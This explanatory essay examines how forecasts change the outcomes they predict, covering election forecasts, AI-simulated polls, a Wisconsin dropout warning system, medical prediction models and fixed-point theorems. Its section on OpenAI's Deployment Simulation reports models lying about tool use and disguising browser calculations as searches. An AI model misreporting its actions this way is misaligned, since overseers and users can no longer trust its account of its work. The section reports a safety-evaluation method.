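In a follow-up, the researchers told players that their group had anywhere from about 32 to about 512 members. A vote is much less likely to be decisive in a larger group, but the forecast had the same effect, so the players were not working out P. People seem to form a rough impression of whether the race is still open, which makes it more plausible that the result carries over to elections with millions of voters, where P is always tiny. The game still leaves out most of what gets people to vote, including habit and party loyalty.

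In the earlier experiment with the imaginary Senate race, about 93% of people said they would vote, whichever kind of projection they saw. Turnout clearly dropped only when voting cost money. Researchers who show a forecast to simulated voters and ask whether they still intend to vote could therefore miss the effect, even if the simulation matched people's stated intentions perfectly.

Win probabilities discourage voters more than vote shares do, so it matters how a company turns simulated votes into a chance of winning. Suppose 52% of 5,000 simulated voters choose the leader. If the company treats them as 5,000 independent people, the margin of error is tiny and the leader's chance of winning comes out at 99.8%. But in Verasight's test, simulated Senate forecasts missed the margin between candidates by 8.3 points, or about 4 points of vote share. With an error of that size, the leader's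 chance is only about 69%. If the pattern in the game holds for odds this far from even, publishing the 99.8% figure would lower turnout by about 8 points, while publishing the 69% figure would lower it by about 3.

Some simulated forecasts are less confident. *AI polls are fake polls*, an article on the forecaster Nate Silver's website, reports that three days before the 2024 US presidential election, Aaru gave Kamala Harris a 50.5% chance of winning. A forecast that close to even would have discouraged almost no one in the game.

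### When both effects occur in one election

An election forecast can draw votes to the leader (the bandwagon effect) and also keep her supporters at home, so the rule gives no single answer. Suppose 1,000 people would vote without a forecast, 520 for the leader and 480 for her opponent. A newspaper projects that she will get 55%, and 10 of her opponent's supporters switch to her. Her lead grows from 40 votes to 60, because each switch adds a vote to one side and takes one from the other. The forecast may also keep some of her supporters at home out of complacency and some of her opponent's out of despair. Each person who stays home changes the lead by only one vote, so the forecast shrinks her lead only if she loses at least 21 more voters this way than her opponent does.

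If 44 people stay home, 22 from each side, she wins by 508 to 448. That is 53.1% of the vote, closer to the forecast than the original 52%. If the same number stay home but 40 are her supporters and only 4 are his, she wins by 490 to 466. That is 51.3%, further from the forecast than the original 52%, so the forecast is self-defeating.

The direction of the effect therefore depends on whether a lopsided forecast discourages one side more than the other. In the game, people on the leading and trailing teams reacted alike. In the Senate experiment, seeing a probability made people more certain of the result mainly when their own candidate was ahead, which could make the leader's supporters more complacent. But *Are They Willing to Participate?* (2025), a review of turnout research, cites several studies in which the bandwagon effect brought out more of the leader's supporters. A published forecast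 seems most likely to shift vote shares slightly toward the leader and lower overall turnout.

Some French overseas territories used to vote after exit polls from the mainland had revealed the likely winner, until a reform changed the schedule. Rebecca Morton and colleagues used the change to measure how knowing the exit polls affected voters. According to Westwood and colleagues, turnout was 12 points lower when voters knew them. Dahlgaard and colleagues count the same study among those that found a bandwagon effect. An ordinary forecast should have a smaller effect, because an exit poll is almost a result.

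Westwood and colleagues also ask whether forecasts helped defeat Hillary Clinton in 2016. Forecasters gave her a 70–99% chance of winning, and these forecasts appeared mostly in outlets with left-leaning audiences. More than 30% of Democrats in a national survey expected her to win comfortably. In surveys since 1952, people who expected one candidate to win "by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote.

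By these figures, even if forecasts caused all of that confidence and the confidence kept people home, Clinton lost roughly 0.75% of her supporters, or a little under 0.4 points of margin. She lost Michigan by 0.2 points, but to win the presidency she also needed a state that she lost by at least 0.7 points, so the forecasts probably did not decide the election. The effects in the game were much larger and would have been enough to change the result, but only if most of her supporters saw the forecasts and treated a presidential vote like a $1 purchase.

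### Forecasts labeled as simulations

In these experiments, people thought they were seeing what other people had said or done. They might trust a forecast from a simulated population less. Apparently no published experiment has shown people the same number under two labels, "poll" and "AI simulation", and compared how much they believe it or whether they act on it. Such an experiment would be inexpensive, and the Danish design would need only one more version of the text.

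The closest evidence is indirect and comes from the 2025 herding study, in which people played an online game that rewarded them for choosing what the minority chose. Some knew that the other players were bots. This changed what they expected the others to do but had little effect on their own choices, and some people kept following the majority although it cost them money. A label might likewise change beliefs more than behavior. But the bots' choices affected the outcome of the game, whereas simulated residents don't take up seats on the bus.

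How much a label should matter depends on why people follow the crowd. A simulated line outside a restaurant is poor evidence about the food, because none of the simulated customers has eaten there. A simulated forecast of how many people will join a messaging app is useful to the extent that it is accurate, whoever or whatever produced it. A person who does not believe a forecast may still act on it if she thinks others do. In Merton's story of the bank, a depositor who knew the rumor was false would still have been wise to withdraw her savings early.

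People who work with polls are wary of simulated respondents. Pew Research Center's Courtney Kennedy has said that Pew interviews only real people and does not use AI to say what the public thinks. Gallup, which is testing simulated respondents, acknowledges that they could erode public trust. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) explains why the site leaves simulated polls out of its polling averages, which keeps them from one large audience. Even Aaru's cofounder Ned Koh has described a sales pitch that starts by telling clients not to take his company's accuracy on trust, according to Fortune (2026). None of this measures what ordinary readers believe, and pollsters have a stake in the question because simulated polls compete with theirs.

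Readers may never see the label. In March 2026 the nonprofit Heartland Forward published what it called a poll on deaths related to pregnancy and childbirth, but the answers came from people simulated by Aaru. Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) states that 88% of "Americans" view the problem as serious, and that nearly 60% of "respondents" report that they or someone close to them had complications in pregnancy or childbirth. Because the respondents were simulated, they had no pregnancies or relatives to report on. The document explains at the end that Aaru simulates individuals, and claims that this approach avoids the bias of traditional polling.

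Axios then cited the finding that most people trust their doctors and nurses, but did not mention the simulation (New Statesman, 2026). Weatherby and Recht write in *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good* that readers could have discovered it by clicking through the links. After criticism, Axios added an editor's note identifying Aaru as an "AI simulation research firm" (quoted in Tangermann, *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*). A separate local Axios story, *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026), gave the 88% as the share of Americans who recognize the problem and attributed it to the nonprofit's research. It did not mention Aaru or simulation either.

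Nobody has measured whether the 88% figure changed any reader's opinion. If it did, the bandwagon experiments suggest it made more people see the problem as serious.

Pollsters can also mix simulated answers into an ordinary poll. Around the same time, the Public Sentiment Institute combined 373 real respondents with 114 AI agents, so 23% of its sample was simulated. *AI polls are fake polls* reports that even a cofounder of Electric Twin, which sells simulated audiences, did not think this approach particularly defensible. Most readers of a poll like this will see a percentage in a headline and assume that it came from people, so they are unlikely to consider whether they trust AI forecasts.

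## When a government or company acts on the forecast

A forecast can change people's behavior even if none of them sees it. Suppose the transport office keeps its night bus forecast confidential but uses it to write the timetable. If the simulation predicts that 30% of residents will ride, the office runs a bus every 15 minutes, and 24% ride. If it predicts 10%, the office runs one bus an hour, and 9% ride. In terms of the response function, R(30) = 24 and R(10) = 9. An office that received the 10% forecast would think its simulation was very accurate, although more frequent buses would have attracted far more riders.

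*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) lists four conditions for such a prophecy, and the bus example meets all of them. The office believes the forecast (credibility) and uses it (employment), ridership depends on how the office uses it (employment sensitivity), and the predicted ridership then occurs (realization). Residents respond only to the timetable, so it doesn't matter whether they would have trusted an AI forecast.

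An office that uses a forecast to write a timetable can foresee part of the effect, because it decides what the timetable says. Zezulka and Genin make a similar point in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* about agencies that use predictions about individuals to decide who gets help. The effects of such decisions are partly intended and somewhat easier to anticipate than the public's reaction to a published figure.

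### Warnings that prompt prevention

A warning can look wrong because people acted on it and improved the outcome. Suppose a school learns that a group of students has a 60% chance of graduating on time. It gives them tutoring, and 75% graduate on time. The forecast now looks 15 points too low, although 60% may have been exactly right for those students without tutoring.

Wisconsin ran a student warning system from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). It used more than 40 facts about each middle school student, such as test scores and family income, to estimate the student's chance of graduating from high school on time. About 11% of students were labeled high-risk and 6% moderate-risk, and the state recommended that schools attend to the high-risk students first. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public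 Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) argue that a high-risk prediction ought to turn out wrong, since the label is meant to get the student help.

About 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. The labels sorted students well, but we can't tell from these figures whether the labels helped anyone, because high-risk students might have done even worse without them.

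To estimate the effect of the label, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just above and just below the cutoff. A student with a predicted 75% chance of graduating was labeled high risk and one with a 76% chance was labeled moderate risk, though the two were practically alike. If graduation rates jump at the cutoff, the label is the likely cause. Among 1,888 students close to the cutoff, they estimated that the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by about 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 12 points, so the data are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or a slight harm. The estimate applies only to students near the cutoff, who are not the ones with the lowest predicted chances of graduating.

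The system consistently underestimated students' chances, but successful prevention probably explains little of this. About 80% of White students with scores around 35% graduated on time. A 5-point effect cannot explain a 45-point gap unless the label helped these students far more than those near the cutoff. Most of the gap was probably ordinary prediction error. Non-White students who graduated at the same rate had scores closer to 60%, so a school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the White students first.

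*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that the state set no rules for how schools should act on the scores and did not systematically collect data on what they did. The small estimated effect could therefore mean that tutoring and counseling did little, or that few students received any.

The label may also have discouraged some students. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), Kennise Perry, whose Wisconsin schools probably considered her high risk, objected that when schools label students this way, "you're not even giving them a chance". If the label got some students help and discouraged others, the 5 points are the net effect.

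More accurate forecasts might not have helped much either. Perdomo and colleagues built one model that used only facts about schools and districts, and another that also used facts about individual students. Of the 11% of students rated most at risk, 68% graduated on time in the first model's group and 61% in the second's. Many students in both groups didn't graduate on time, so a program that raises the on-time graduation rate by 5 percentage points would do about as much good in either. When a forecast is used to allocate help, extra accuracy is worth pursuing only if it leads to better decisions about who gets help or what kind.

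### Forecasts of failure that withdraw support

An agency can also respond to a forecast of a poor outcome by withholding help. Zezulka and Genin describe an employment office, based on a recent Austrian case, that predicts who will stay unemployed for a long time. If caseworkers think high-risk people will fail anyway and give the scarce training places to others, the high-risk people stay unemployed, as predicted.

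In an earlier analysis of Swiss data, Zezulka and Genin found that high-risk workers were less likely to get into the most effective programs, although they stood to benefit the most. If an office kept withholding training from these workers, its records would show accurate forecasts even though it was denying training to the people who would benefit most. Zezulka and Genin consider this error harder to detect than a forecast that defeats itself. If doctors send home patients who were forecast to be low-risk and many of them die, the doctors at least learn that something is wrong.

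Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that an accurate medical model can do harm in this way without becoming less accurate by a standard measure. In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare patients who would suffer the side effects for little benefit. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor is growing, then treats only patients with a good forecast. But fast-growing tumors, which lead to a poor forecast, respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it helps.

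Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumors and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months, and the model predicts both rates correctly. Radiotherapy doesn't affect survival in the first group. Without it, only 20 of the second group survive, so the new policy causes 20 additional deaths.

Hospitals often judge a model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died (counting ties as half). A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In this example, the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the model had improved.

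A useful model can become less accurate because people act on its forecasts. Suppose 100 patients have a 40% risk of a heart attack and another 100 have a 10% risk, and doctors give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. That prevents 20 heart attacks, but the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups' risks are now closer. The hospital might abandon the model because of this drop.

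In both examples, the model predicted 40% for a group and the result was 20%, so a calibration check would show that something had changed. But it would not show whether the hospital had caused 20 deaths or prevented 20 heart attacks. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors use it has not improved their decisions, because either nobody's treatment changed or the changes did not affect the outcome.

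These proofs cover a simple case in which doctors treated either everyone or no one before the model was introduced, and the model divides patients into two groups. Van Amsterdam and colleagues supported the proofs with numerical experiments but used no patient data, so their work shows that such harm can occur under ordinary conditions, but not how often it does. Doctors do follow policies of this kind. For example, they use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients who are likely to do badly.

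Disputes about whether further treatment is futile raise the same problem. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* points out that when doctors consider treatment futile and withdraw it, the patient's death seems to prove them right. Mertens distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about, as when the patient would have died even with treatment. The hospital's records look the same in both cases, so doctors cannot learn from them whether to continue treatment next time.

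If a company spends the least on advertising the product its simulated customers liked least, that product will probably sell worst. The simulation will then seem accurate, even if the smaller advertising budget caused the low sales.

### Options nobody tries

If the city cancels the night bus because simulated residents show little interest, it will have no ridership figure to compare with the forecast. The employment office and the hospital, by contrast, could look at what happened to the people they turned away.

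This happened on a small scale in an emergency-planning project. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes over a year of work with a university's emergency team on how to evacuate its graduation ceremony. The final simulation had about 13,000 agents, representing students, relatives and the volunteers who direct the crowd. Each agent received announcements, exchanged messages with its group and chose where to go, while ordinary software simulated walking and collisions.

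The team compared several plans by how long 80% of the crowd took to get out. Moving the volunteers made little difference, but opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time by 23%. A staff member then suggested a gate behind the stage, which did worse than the northwest exit in the simulation. Because the team dropped the idea, nobody will find out whether the simulation was right about that gate.

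The forecasts for the plans the university adopted are also untested. The university changed its volunteer training and introduced different procedures for different kinds of emergency, while the northwest exit went to a feasibility review. The team trusted the simulation because it matched how they had seen the crowd leave on a normal day. But no emergency occurred during the project, and people may behave quite differently during a bomb threat. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the changes make anyone safer.

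A rejected option can also improve without anyone noticing. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. Suppose stem cell transplant recipients fall below that line. If ECMO later improves enough to save many of them, the hospital won't learn this from its own patients, because it doesn't give transplant recipients ECMO.

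Testing only the chosen options also gives a misleading picture of the simulation's accuracy. Choosing the options with the highest forecasts tends to select those whose forecasts are too high, and options whose forecasts are too low are less likely to be built and tested. Suppose two bus routes would each attract 20% of residents, but the simulation predicts 25% for one and 15% for the other. The city opens the first route, sees 20%, and concludes that the simulation's forecasts are 5 points too high. If it then subtracts 5 points from every forecast, the second route's forecast falls to 10%, doubling its error.

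### The Lucas critique

Forecasts of a new policy's effects usually rely on data from before the policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that governments' forecasts could fail because they used statistical relations that depended on how people had made decisions under the old policy, and people decide differently once the policy changes.

The usual example is inflation and unemployment. In past data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, so a government might try to reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the relation existed partly because inflation took people by surprise. Firms saw the prices of their own products rise, mistook this for stronger demand and hired more workers. If the government keeps inflation high every year, firms and workers come to expect it and build it into prices and wages. The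 extra hiring then stops, and high inflation no longer comes with low unemployment.

The same thing could happen with bus fares. Suppose ridership rose by 10 points whenever the city held a half-price week, and the transport office expects a permanent half-price fare to do the same. But if some riders only moved trips from other weeks, a permanent discount might add just 4 points. It could also add more than 10, because a household might sell its car if it knew the discount would last. The office can't tell from the half-price weeks which will happen.

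This effect can occur even if nobody knows about the forecast, because people are responding to the new policy itself. Lucas's remedy was to model what stays the same when the policy changes, such as people's goals and the limits they face, and use that to work out how they would choose under the new rules. Consistent with his critique, some past relations still hold well enough to be useful after a policy change, but identifying them requires evidence.

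A relation can also break down because officials or doctors change what they do. Zezulka and Genin discuss a model, based on a study from Pittsburgh, in which pneumonia patients with asthma appeared less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. They appeared to be at lower risk because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the model to decide who could safely go home, they would have taken away the care that made these patients low risk.

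### Can simulated respondents reason about new rules?

Simulating respondents with a language model might avoid the problem because the prompt can describe the new rule. Suppose the city considers free travel for anyone who brings a neighbor. A statistical model of past fares has no data on such an offer, but a language model can simulate how a resident would respond to it, given her job, her budget and her neighbors. That resembles Lucas's remedy, since it starts with a person's goals and circumstances instead of past ridership. It also helps explain how GPT-4 could rank the treatments in Ashokkumar's 70 experiments fairly well from descriptions alone.

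In *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), of the consulting firm PwC, tested the idea on real policies. They simulated how people in the United Arab Emirates changed their movements under Covid restrictions. They gave a language model ten personas, a date and a measure of how strict the rules were, and asked how likely each persona was to go to work, go shopping and so on. They used data from the first year of the pandemic to convert the answers into changes in movement, then predicted movement from October 2021 onward. The average error was 20.7% lower than that of a standard statistical model.

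The simulation's lower average error comes entirely from one of the six kinds of movement, trips to workplaces, where its error was 7.6 points and the statistical model's was 70.5. A gap that large suggests that something had gone badly wrong with the statistical model. Over the other five, the simulation's error averaged 29.4 points and the statistical model's 24.9. The test also covered only ten dates, all after the restrictions had stopped being new, and the language model's training data probably included text about the pandemic. The result is therefore weak evidence that simulations can predict how people respond to unfamiliar rules.

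A language model learns about people only from records of how they behaved under the rules in place at the time. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can mislead companies that test a new chatbot on simulated users before releasing it. In the paper's example, a shopping assistant can recommend either of two items. Customers buy the good one 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the poor one 20%. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase.

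Developers commonly label each past conversation with its outcome, then train simulated users to behave in a way that fits the label. Suppose a company uses simulated customers trained this way to test a new assistant that always recommends the good item. Real customers would buy 80% of the time, but the simulated ones would buy 50% of the time, as they did with the old assistant, because the labels come from its conversations. The company would see no improvement and might scrap the better assistant.

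Tennenholtz and colleagues, at Google, also tested this with real conversations. They trained simulated users on people's conversations with nine shopping assistants, then tried them on four new assistants, one of which was very terse. Real people's messages to the terse assistant averaged 11.7 words, and 11.9% of the people expressed negative feelings. The standard simulated users averaged 25.4 words per message, and 26.8% of them expressed negative feelings.

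An improved version of the simulation came very close to real people, at 11.8 words and 12.2%. It received the new assistant's instructions and updated each simulated user's state of mind during the conversation, instead of fixing the ending in advance. So a simulation trained under one policy can work under another, at least in a setting as limited as conversations about shoes.

Whether simulated respondents escape the Lucas critique therefore seems to depend a lot on what their profiles contain. If a profile says a resident never takes the bus at night, her simulated counterpart will probably reject any night bus, because the profile records a choice she made under the old service. If it says she feels unsafe waiting alone, the simulated resident can respond to a busier stop or a new shelter. Interviews like those behind Park's agents contain both past choices and the feelings behind them.

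Most of the experiments that language models predict well measure reactions within minutes, but people may take months to learn how a new rule works, find loopholes in it or rearrange their lives around it. Simulated respondents are therefore probably more useful for predicting people's first reaction to a policy than their behavior a year later, though this is a guess from indirect evidence.

### Testing messages and products before release

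GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, has built a tool called Echo that tests draft announcements on simulated citizens. *Before It Goes Public* (GovTech Singapore, September 2026) explains that an official pastes in a draft and simulated Singaporeans describe how they might react. Their answers draw on transcripts of real focus groups. In one test, the draft announced $2 billion to help employers raise low wages over three years. A simulated business owner raised concerns about costs, and a persona described as a critical intellectual asked what would change once the money ran out.

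GovTech Singapore wants officials to treat the personas' reactions as hypotheses, not as a forecast of public opinion, and then hold better focus groups with real people. That caution is sensible because an official who follows the tool's advice can no longer check whether it was right. If the official deletes a sentence because a persona objected to it, the public never reads it, so a quiet reception could mean either that the deletion prevented objections or that nobody would have minded the sentence. A false alarm usually leads only to some rewriting, though enough of them could make an announcement vague.

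Companies use simulated customers in a similar way. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes studies for twelve industry partners. In one, about 98% of simulated visitors to a professional networking site found the signup page, but only about 1% said they would register. The simulated visitors understood the site but worried about identity checks and what would happen to their documents. If real visitors felt the same, making the signup button easier to find would have been a waste of effort.

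Zhu and colleagues call such results hypotheses for human testing, and one of their checks shows why. Another partner wanted to know how clients would react to changes in a contract. A version with revised payment and liability terms was 17 points more popular than one with only the liability terms revised when the simulated clients had detailed personas, but 16 points less popular when they had none. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the personas may not explain the whole reversal. A company that relied on either result would send out one version and never learn how clients would have reacted to the other.

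### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

AI companies also use simulation to forecast how a new model, rather than its users, will behave after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a method called Deployment Simulation. OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checks the replies for 20 kinds of bad behavior, such as lying about having used a tool. If 15 of every 100,000 replies contain one of these behaviors, OpenAI predicts the same rate after release.

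OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with four models in its GPT-5 series from August 2025 to March 2026. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If a behavior occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would predict 15 or about 7.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

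Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each behavior would be as common as in the previous model. They were more accurate than that assumption on 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these larger changes, but nobody can tell in advance which behaviors will change that much.

The method reuses past requests, so it cannot show how people will change what they ask. OpenAI calls this a major concern because a new model always changes how people use it to some extent. Williams and colleagues measured part of the problem by having GPT-5.4 continue conversations from when GPT-5.2 was in use, and then conversations from its own release. Changes in the conversations accounted for errors of up to a factor of about 2.5. The largest errors came mostly from technical differences between the simulation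 and the real product, which OpenAI should find easier to fix.

That is encouraging, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar models. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would work for a new model with quite different capabilities. The simulation also stops after one reply, so it may miss how users adapt during a conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Williams and colleagues therefore advise reading each forecast as an estimate for the sampled conversations, which may differ from those people have after the release.

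A forecast can also look wrong because a company acted on it. Suppose the simulation predicts 40 lies about tools per 100,000 replies, OpenAI retrains the model, and users then encounter 10. The forecast looks four times too high, although it may have been right about the model before the fix. OpenAI says the method has already helped it decide on such fixes. Williams and colleagues divide their errors into those from changed conversations and those from an unrealistic simulation, and neither category covers errors caused by a fix that the forecast prompted.

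This probably had little effect on the published results. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective, and Williams and colleagues revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after that model's release but before looking at the outcomes. It will matter more as OpenAI relies on the method before releases. OpenAI could address this by rerunning the simulation after the last fix and judging only that forecast, just as a city could question its simulated residents again after changing the timetable.

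If OpenAI withholds a model because of an unfavorable forecast, rerunning the simulation does not help, because there are no public conversations to check the forecast against. OpenAI released all four models in the study, so the median error of 1.5 times does not measure the accuracy of forecasts that stop a release.

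## When a released forecast can still come true

If the transport office knew how residents would react to every figure it might publish, it could look for one that would still be right after they reacted. The 1954 proof shows that such a figure exists, although Morgenstern had thought the search was hopeless. When the forecast is a single number, the proof takes only a few lines.

### The 1954 theorem

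*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) is about prices, and Herbert Simon's paper is about elections. Both assume that the outcome stays within fixed limits, as a share of residents always does (from 0 to 1), and that the response function R is continuous, meaning its graph has no jumps. At least one forecast p is then a fixed point of R (R(p) = p).

To prove this, let g(p) = R(p) − p, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast. If the city forecasts that nobody will ride, the outcome cannot be lower than the forecast, so g(0) ≥ 0. If it forecasts that everybody will ride, the outcome cannot be higher, so g(1) ≤ 0. Since R is continuous, g is too, so by the intermediate value theorem g(p) = 0 for some p from 0 to 1. At that p, the forecast equals the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the same argument as a drawing exercise. Any line drawn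 from the left side of a square to the right side must touch the diagonal that runs from the bottom left corner to the top right, unless the pencil leaves the square or the paper.

The argument also applies to part of the range. The city forecast that 30% would ride, and 12% did. A forecast of 0% could not have been too high, because ridership cannot be negative. If R is continuous, some forecast from 0% to 30% would therefore have come true under the same conditions. The city can infer this from a single failed forecast, but it cannot tell which figure would have been right.

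If the city publishes separate figures for ten districts, proving that some forecast would come true after its release requires Brouwer's fixed point theorem, the general result behind both 1954 papers. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) notes that the theorem has weak conditions but proves only that such a forecast exists. There may be several, and behavior may not settle at any of them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) adds that the 1954 papers did not explain how to find one efficiently.

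### Are choices continuous?

In 1982 the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon had no right to treat discrete choices, such as whether a resident rides the bus, as continuous quantities, and that mathematics alone cannot establish what is possible in society. He also thought the proof unnecessary, since everyone knew that published election forecasts sometimes come true. Simon defended his argument in a reply and returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (Simon, 1997). Barrow (1998) made a similar objection to Aubert's in *In short*, a letter defending his book *Impossibility* against a reviewer, where he insisted that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

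Aubert also criticized social science more broadly in the introduction to a 1984 paper, reprinted in MacTutor's *Karl Aubert on mathematical modelling*. He suggests that social scientists imitate physics because mathematics has such prestige, and remarks that citing a deep theorem is a good way to silence a colleague.

In a large population, it hardly matters that the theorem does not strictly apply, as Aubert and Barrow rightly point out. Suppose 100,000 residents each change their minds at a slightly different forecast. R then moves in jumps of one resident, or 0.001 percentage points. Where R jumps from above the diagonal to below it, one end of the jump must be within 0.0005 points of the diagonal, so some forecast is almost exactly right. Rounding the forecast to a whole percentage would usually cause a much larger error. Klee proved in 1961 that a function with small jumps always has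 a nearly fixed point. Adams and Frick (2025), in *An optimal Brouwer's fixed point theorem for discontinuous functions*, worked out exactly how close to fixed that point must be, for forecasts of any number of quantities.

*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* makes a criticism that is harder to answer, which is that Simon's proof depends mainly on a sociological assumption, not on the mathematics. The theorem starts from a function R, so it assumes that people respond to a given figure in one fixed way. If residents discover that the city adjusts its figures to allow for their reactions, they may start to read a published 30% differently. That would change R itself, and no theorem about R can rule it out.

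The result is also less secure for forecasts more complicated than one number. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### When one decision changes everything

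Large jumps do occur when one office decides for everybody. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example about Covid. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. Without distancing, the outbreak always happens.

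If the forecaster announces 80%, the officials act and there is no outbreak, but if she announces 20%, they do nothing and the outbreak happens. R(p) is 1 for every forecast up to 50% and 0 for every forecast above it. Because of this jump, R(p) never equals p, so no forecast is right. Her smallest possible error is 50 percentage points, when she announces exactly 50%.

Suppose instead that the officials respond gradually, so that their chance of acting rises linearly from 0% at a forecast of 45% to 100% at a forecast of 55%. R is now continuous, and a forecast of 50% comes true. But if the forecaster announces 51%, the officials act with a probability of 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of an outbreak. The forecast is then wrong by 11 points, although it was only 1 point away from the correct one. The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but to find it the forecaster would need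 to know very precisely how the officials respond.

Boeken and colleagues avoid the problem with a conditional forecast, which gives one probability with distancing and another without it. Perdomo proves that R does not need to be continuous if the forecaster may choose her figure partly at random.

### Crowding

Suppose an outdoor pool announces every Friday what share of its season-ticket holders will come on Saturday. If the holders expected an empty pool, 90% of them would come. Each additional 10 points in the forecast keeps another 6% of all holders at home, so if the pool announces a share p, the share that comes is R(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p. The forecast comes true when R(p) = p, which happens at p = 0.5625, or 56.25%.

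The manager doesn't know R, but she can find the fixed point from attendance counts alone by announcing the previous Saturday's attendance each week. On the first Saturday there is no forecast, everyone expects an empty pool, and 90% come. She announces 90% for the second Saturday, and only 36% come. She announces 36% for the third, and 68.4% come. On the fourth, 49.0% come. Attendance keeps swinging above and below the fixed point of 56.25%, but the swings shrink, and by the eighth Saturday it is within one percentage point.

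Economists know this pattern from farming, where a high expected price leads farmers to plant more, which lowers the price at harvest. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) describes how Kurt Rothschild added public forecasts to a model of this pattern in 1964. In his model, if the forecast was exactly right and the market was stable, the price swung by less and less until it reached equilibrium. If the forecast was imperfect, the price never reached equilibrium.

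To compute the right figure in advance, a forecaster needs to know how much people will believe it, because their degree of belief is part of R. Suppose ticket holders would otherwise expect an attendance of 30% and move only halfway from there to the announced figure. If the pool announces 56.25%, they expect about 43%, and 64% of them come. To come true, the forecast would now have to be 62.3%. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's model has a different correct forecast for every degree of belief, so a correct forecast may exist without any forecaster finding it.

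### The slope test

Whether repeated announcements settle down depends on how steep R is at the fixed point. Call the fixed point p\* and the slope of R there s. Close to p\*, the graph of R is nearly a straight line, so

R(p) ≈ p\* + s × (p − p\*).

If a forecast is a distance d from p\*, the outcome is about s × d from p\*. If the forecaster announces that outcome as the next forecast, the next outcome is about s² × d from p\*, and after n rounds the distance is about sⁿ × d. This distance shrinks toward zero if s is between −1 and 1, and grows if s is below −1 or above 1. At the pool, s is −0.6, so each week's forecast is about 60% as far from p\* as the previous week's, and on the opposite side.

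Now suppose ticket holders react twice as strongly to crowds, so R(p) = 1.1 − 1.2p, with attendance kept between 0 and 1. The slope is now −1.2. The fixed point is 50%, so a forecast of 50% would come true whichever Friday the manager announced it. But if the manager starts by announcing 55%, attendance on the following Saturdays is 44%, 57%, 41% and 60%. The swings grow until nobody comes on the thirteenth Saturday. The manager then announces 0%, everybody comes, and the pool alternates between empty and full from then on.

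The manager can fix this by announcing the average of her last forecast and its outcome. After announcing 55% and seeing 44%, she announces 49.5%, and 50.6% come. Her next forecast is 50.05%, which is almost exactly right. Each round of averaging multiplies the forecast's distance from the fixed point by (1 + s)/2, which is −0.1 here. Averaging therefore works well when people overreact in the opposite direction from the forecast, but it can't help when s is above 1, because (1 + s)/2 is then above 1 too.

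If the slope of R is below 1 everywhere, there can be at most one fixed point. Between two fixed points, the outcome would rise by exactly as much as the forecast, so R would have an average slope of 1 there.

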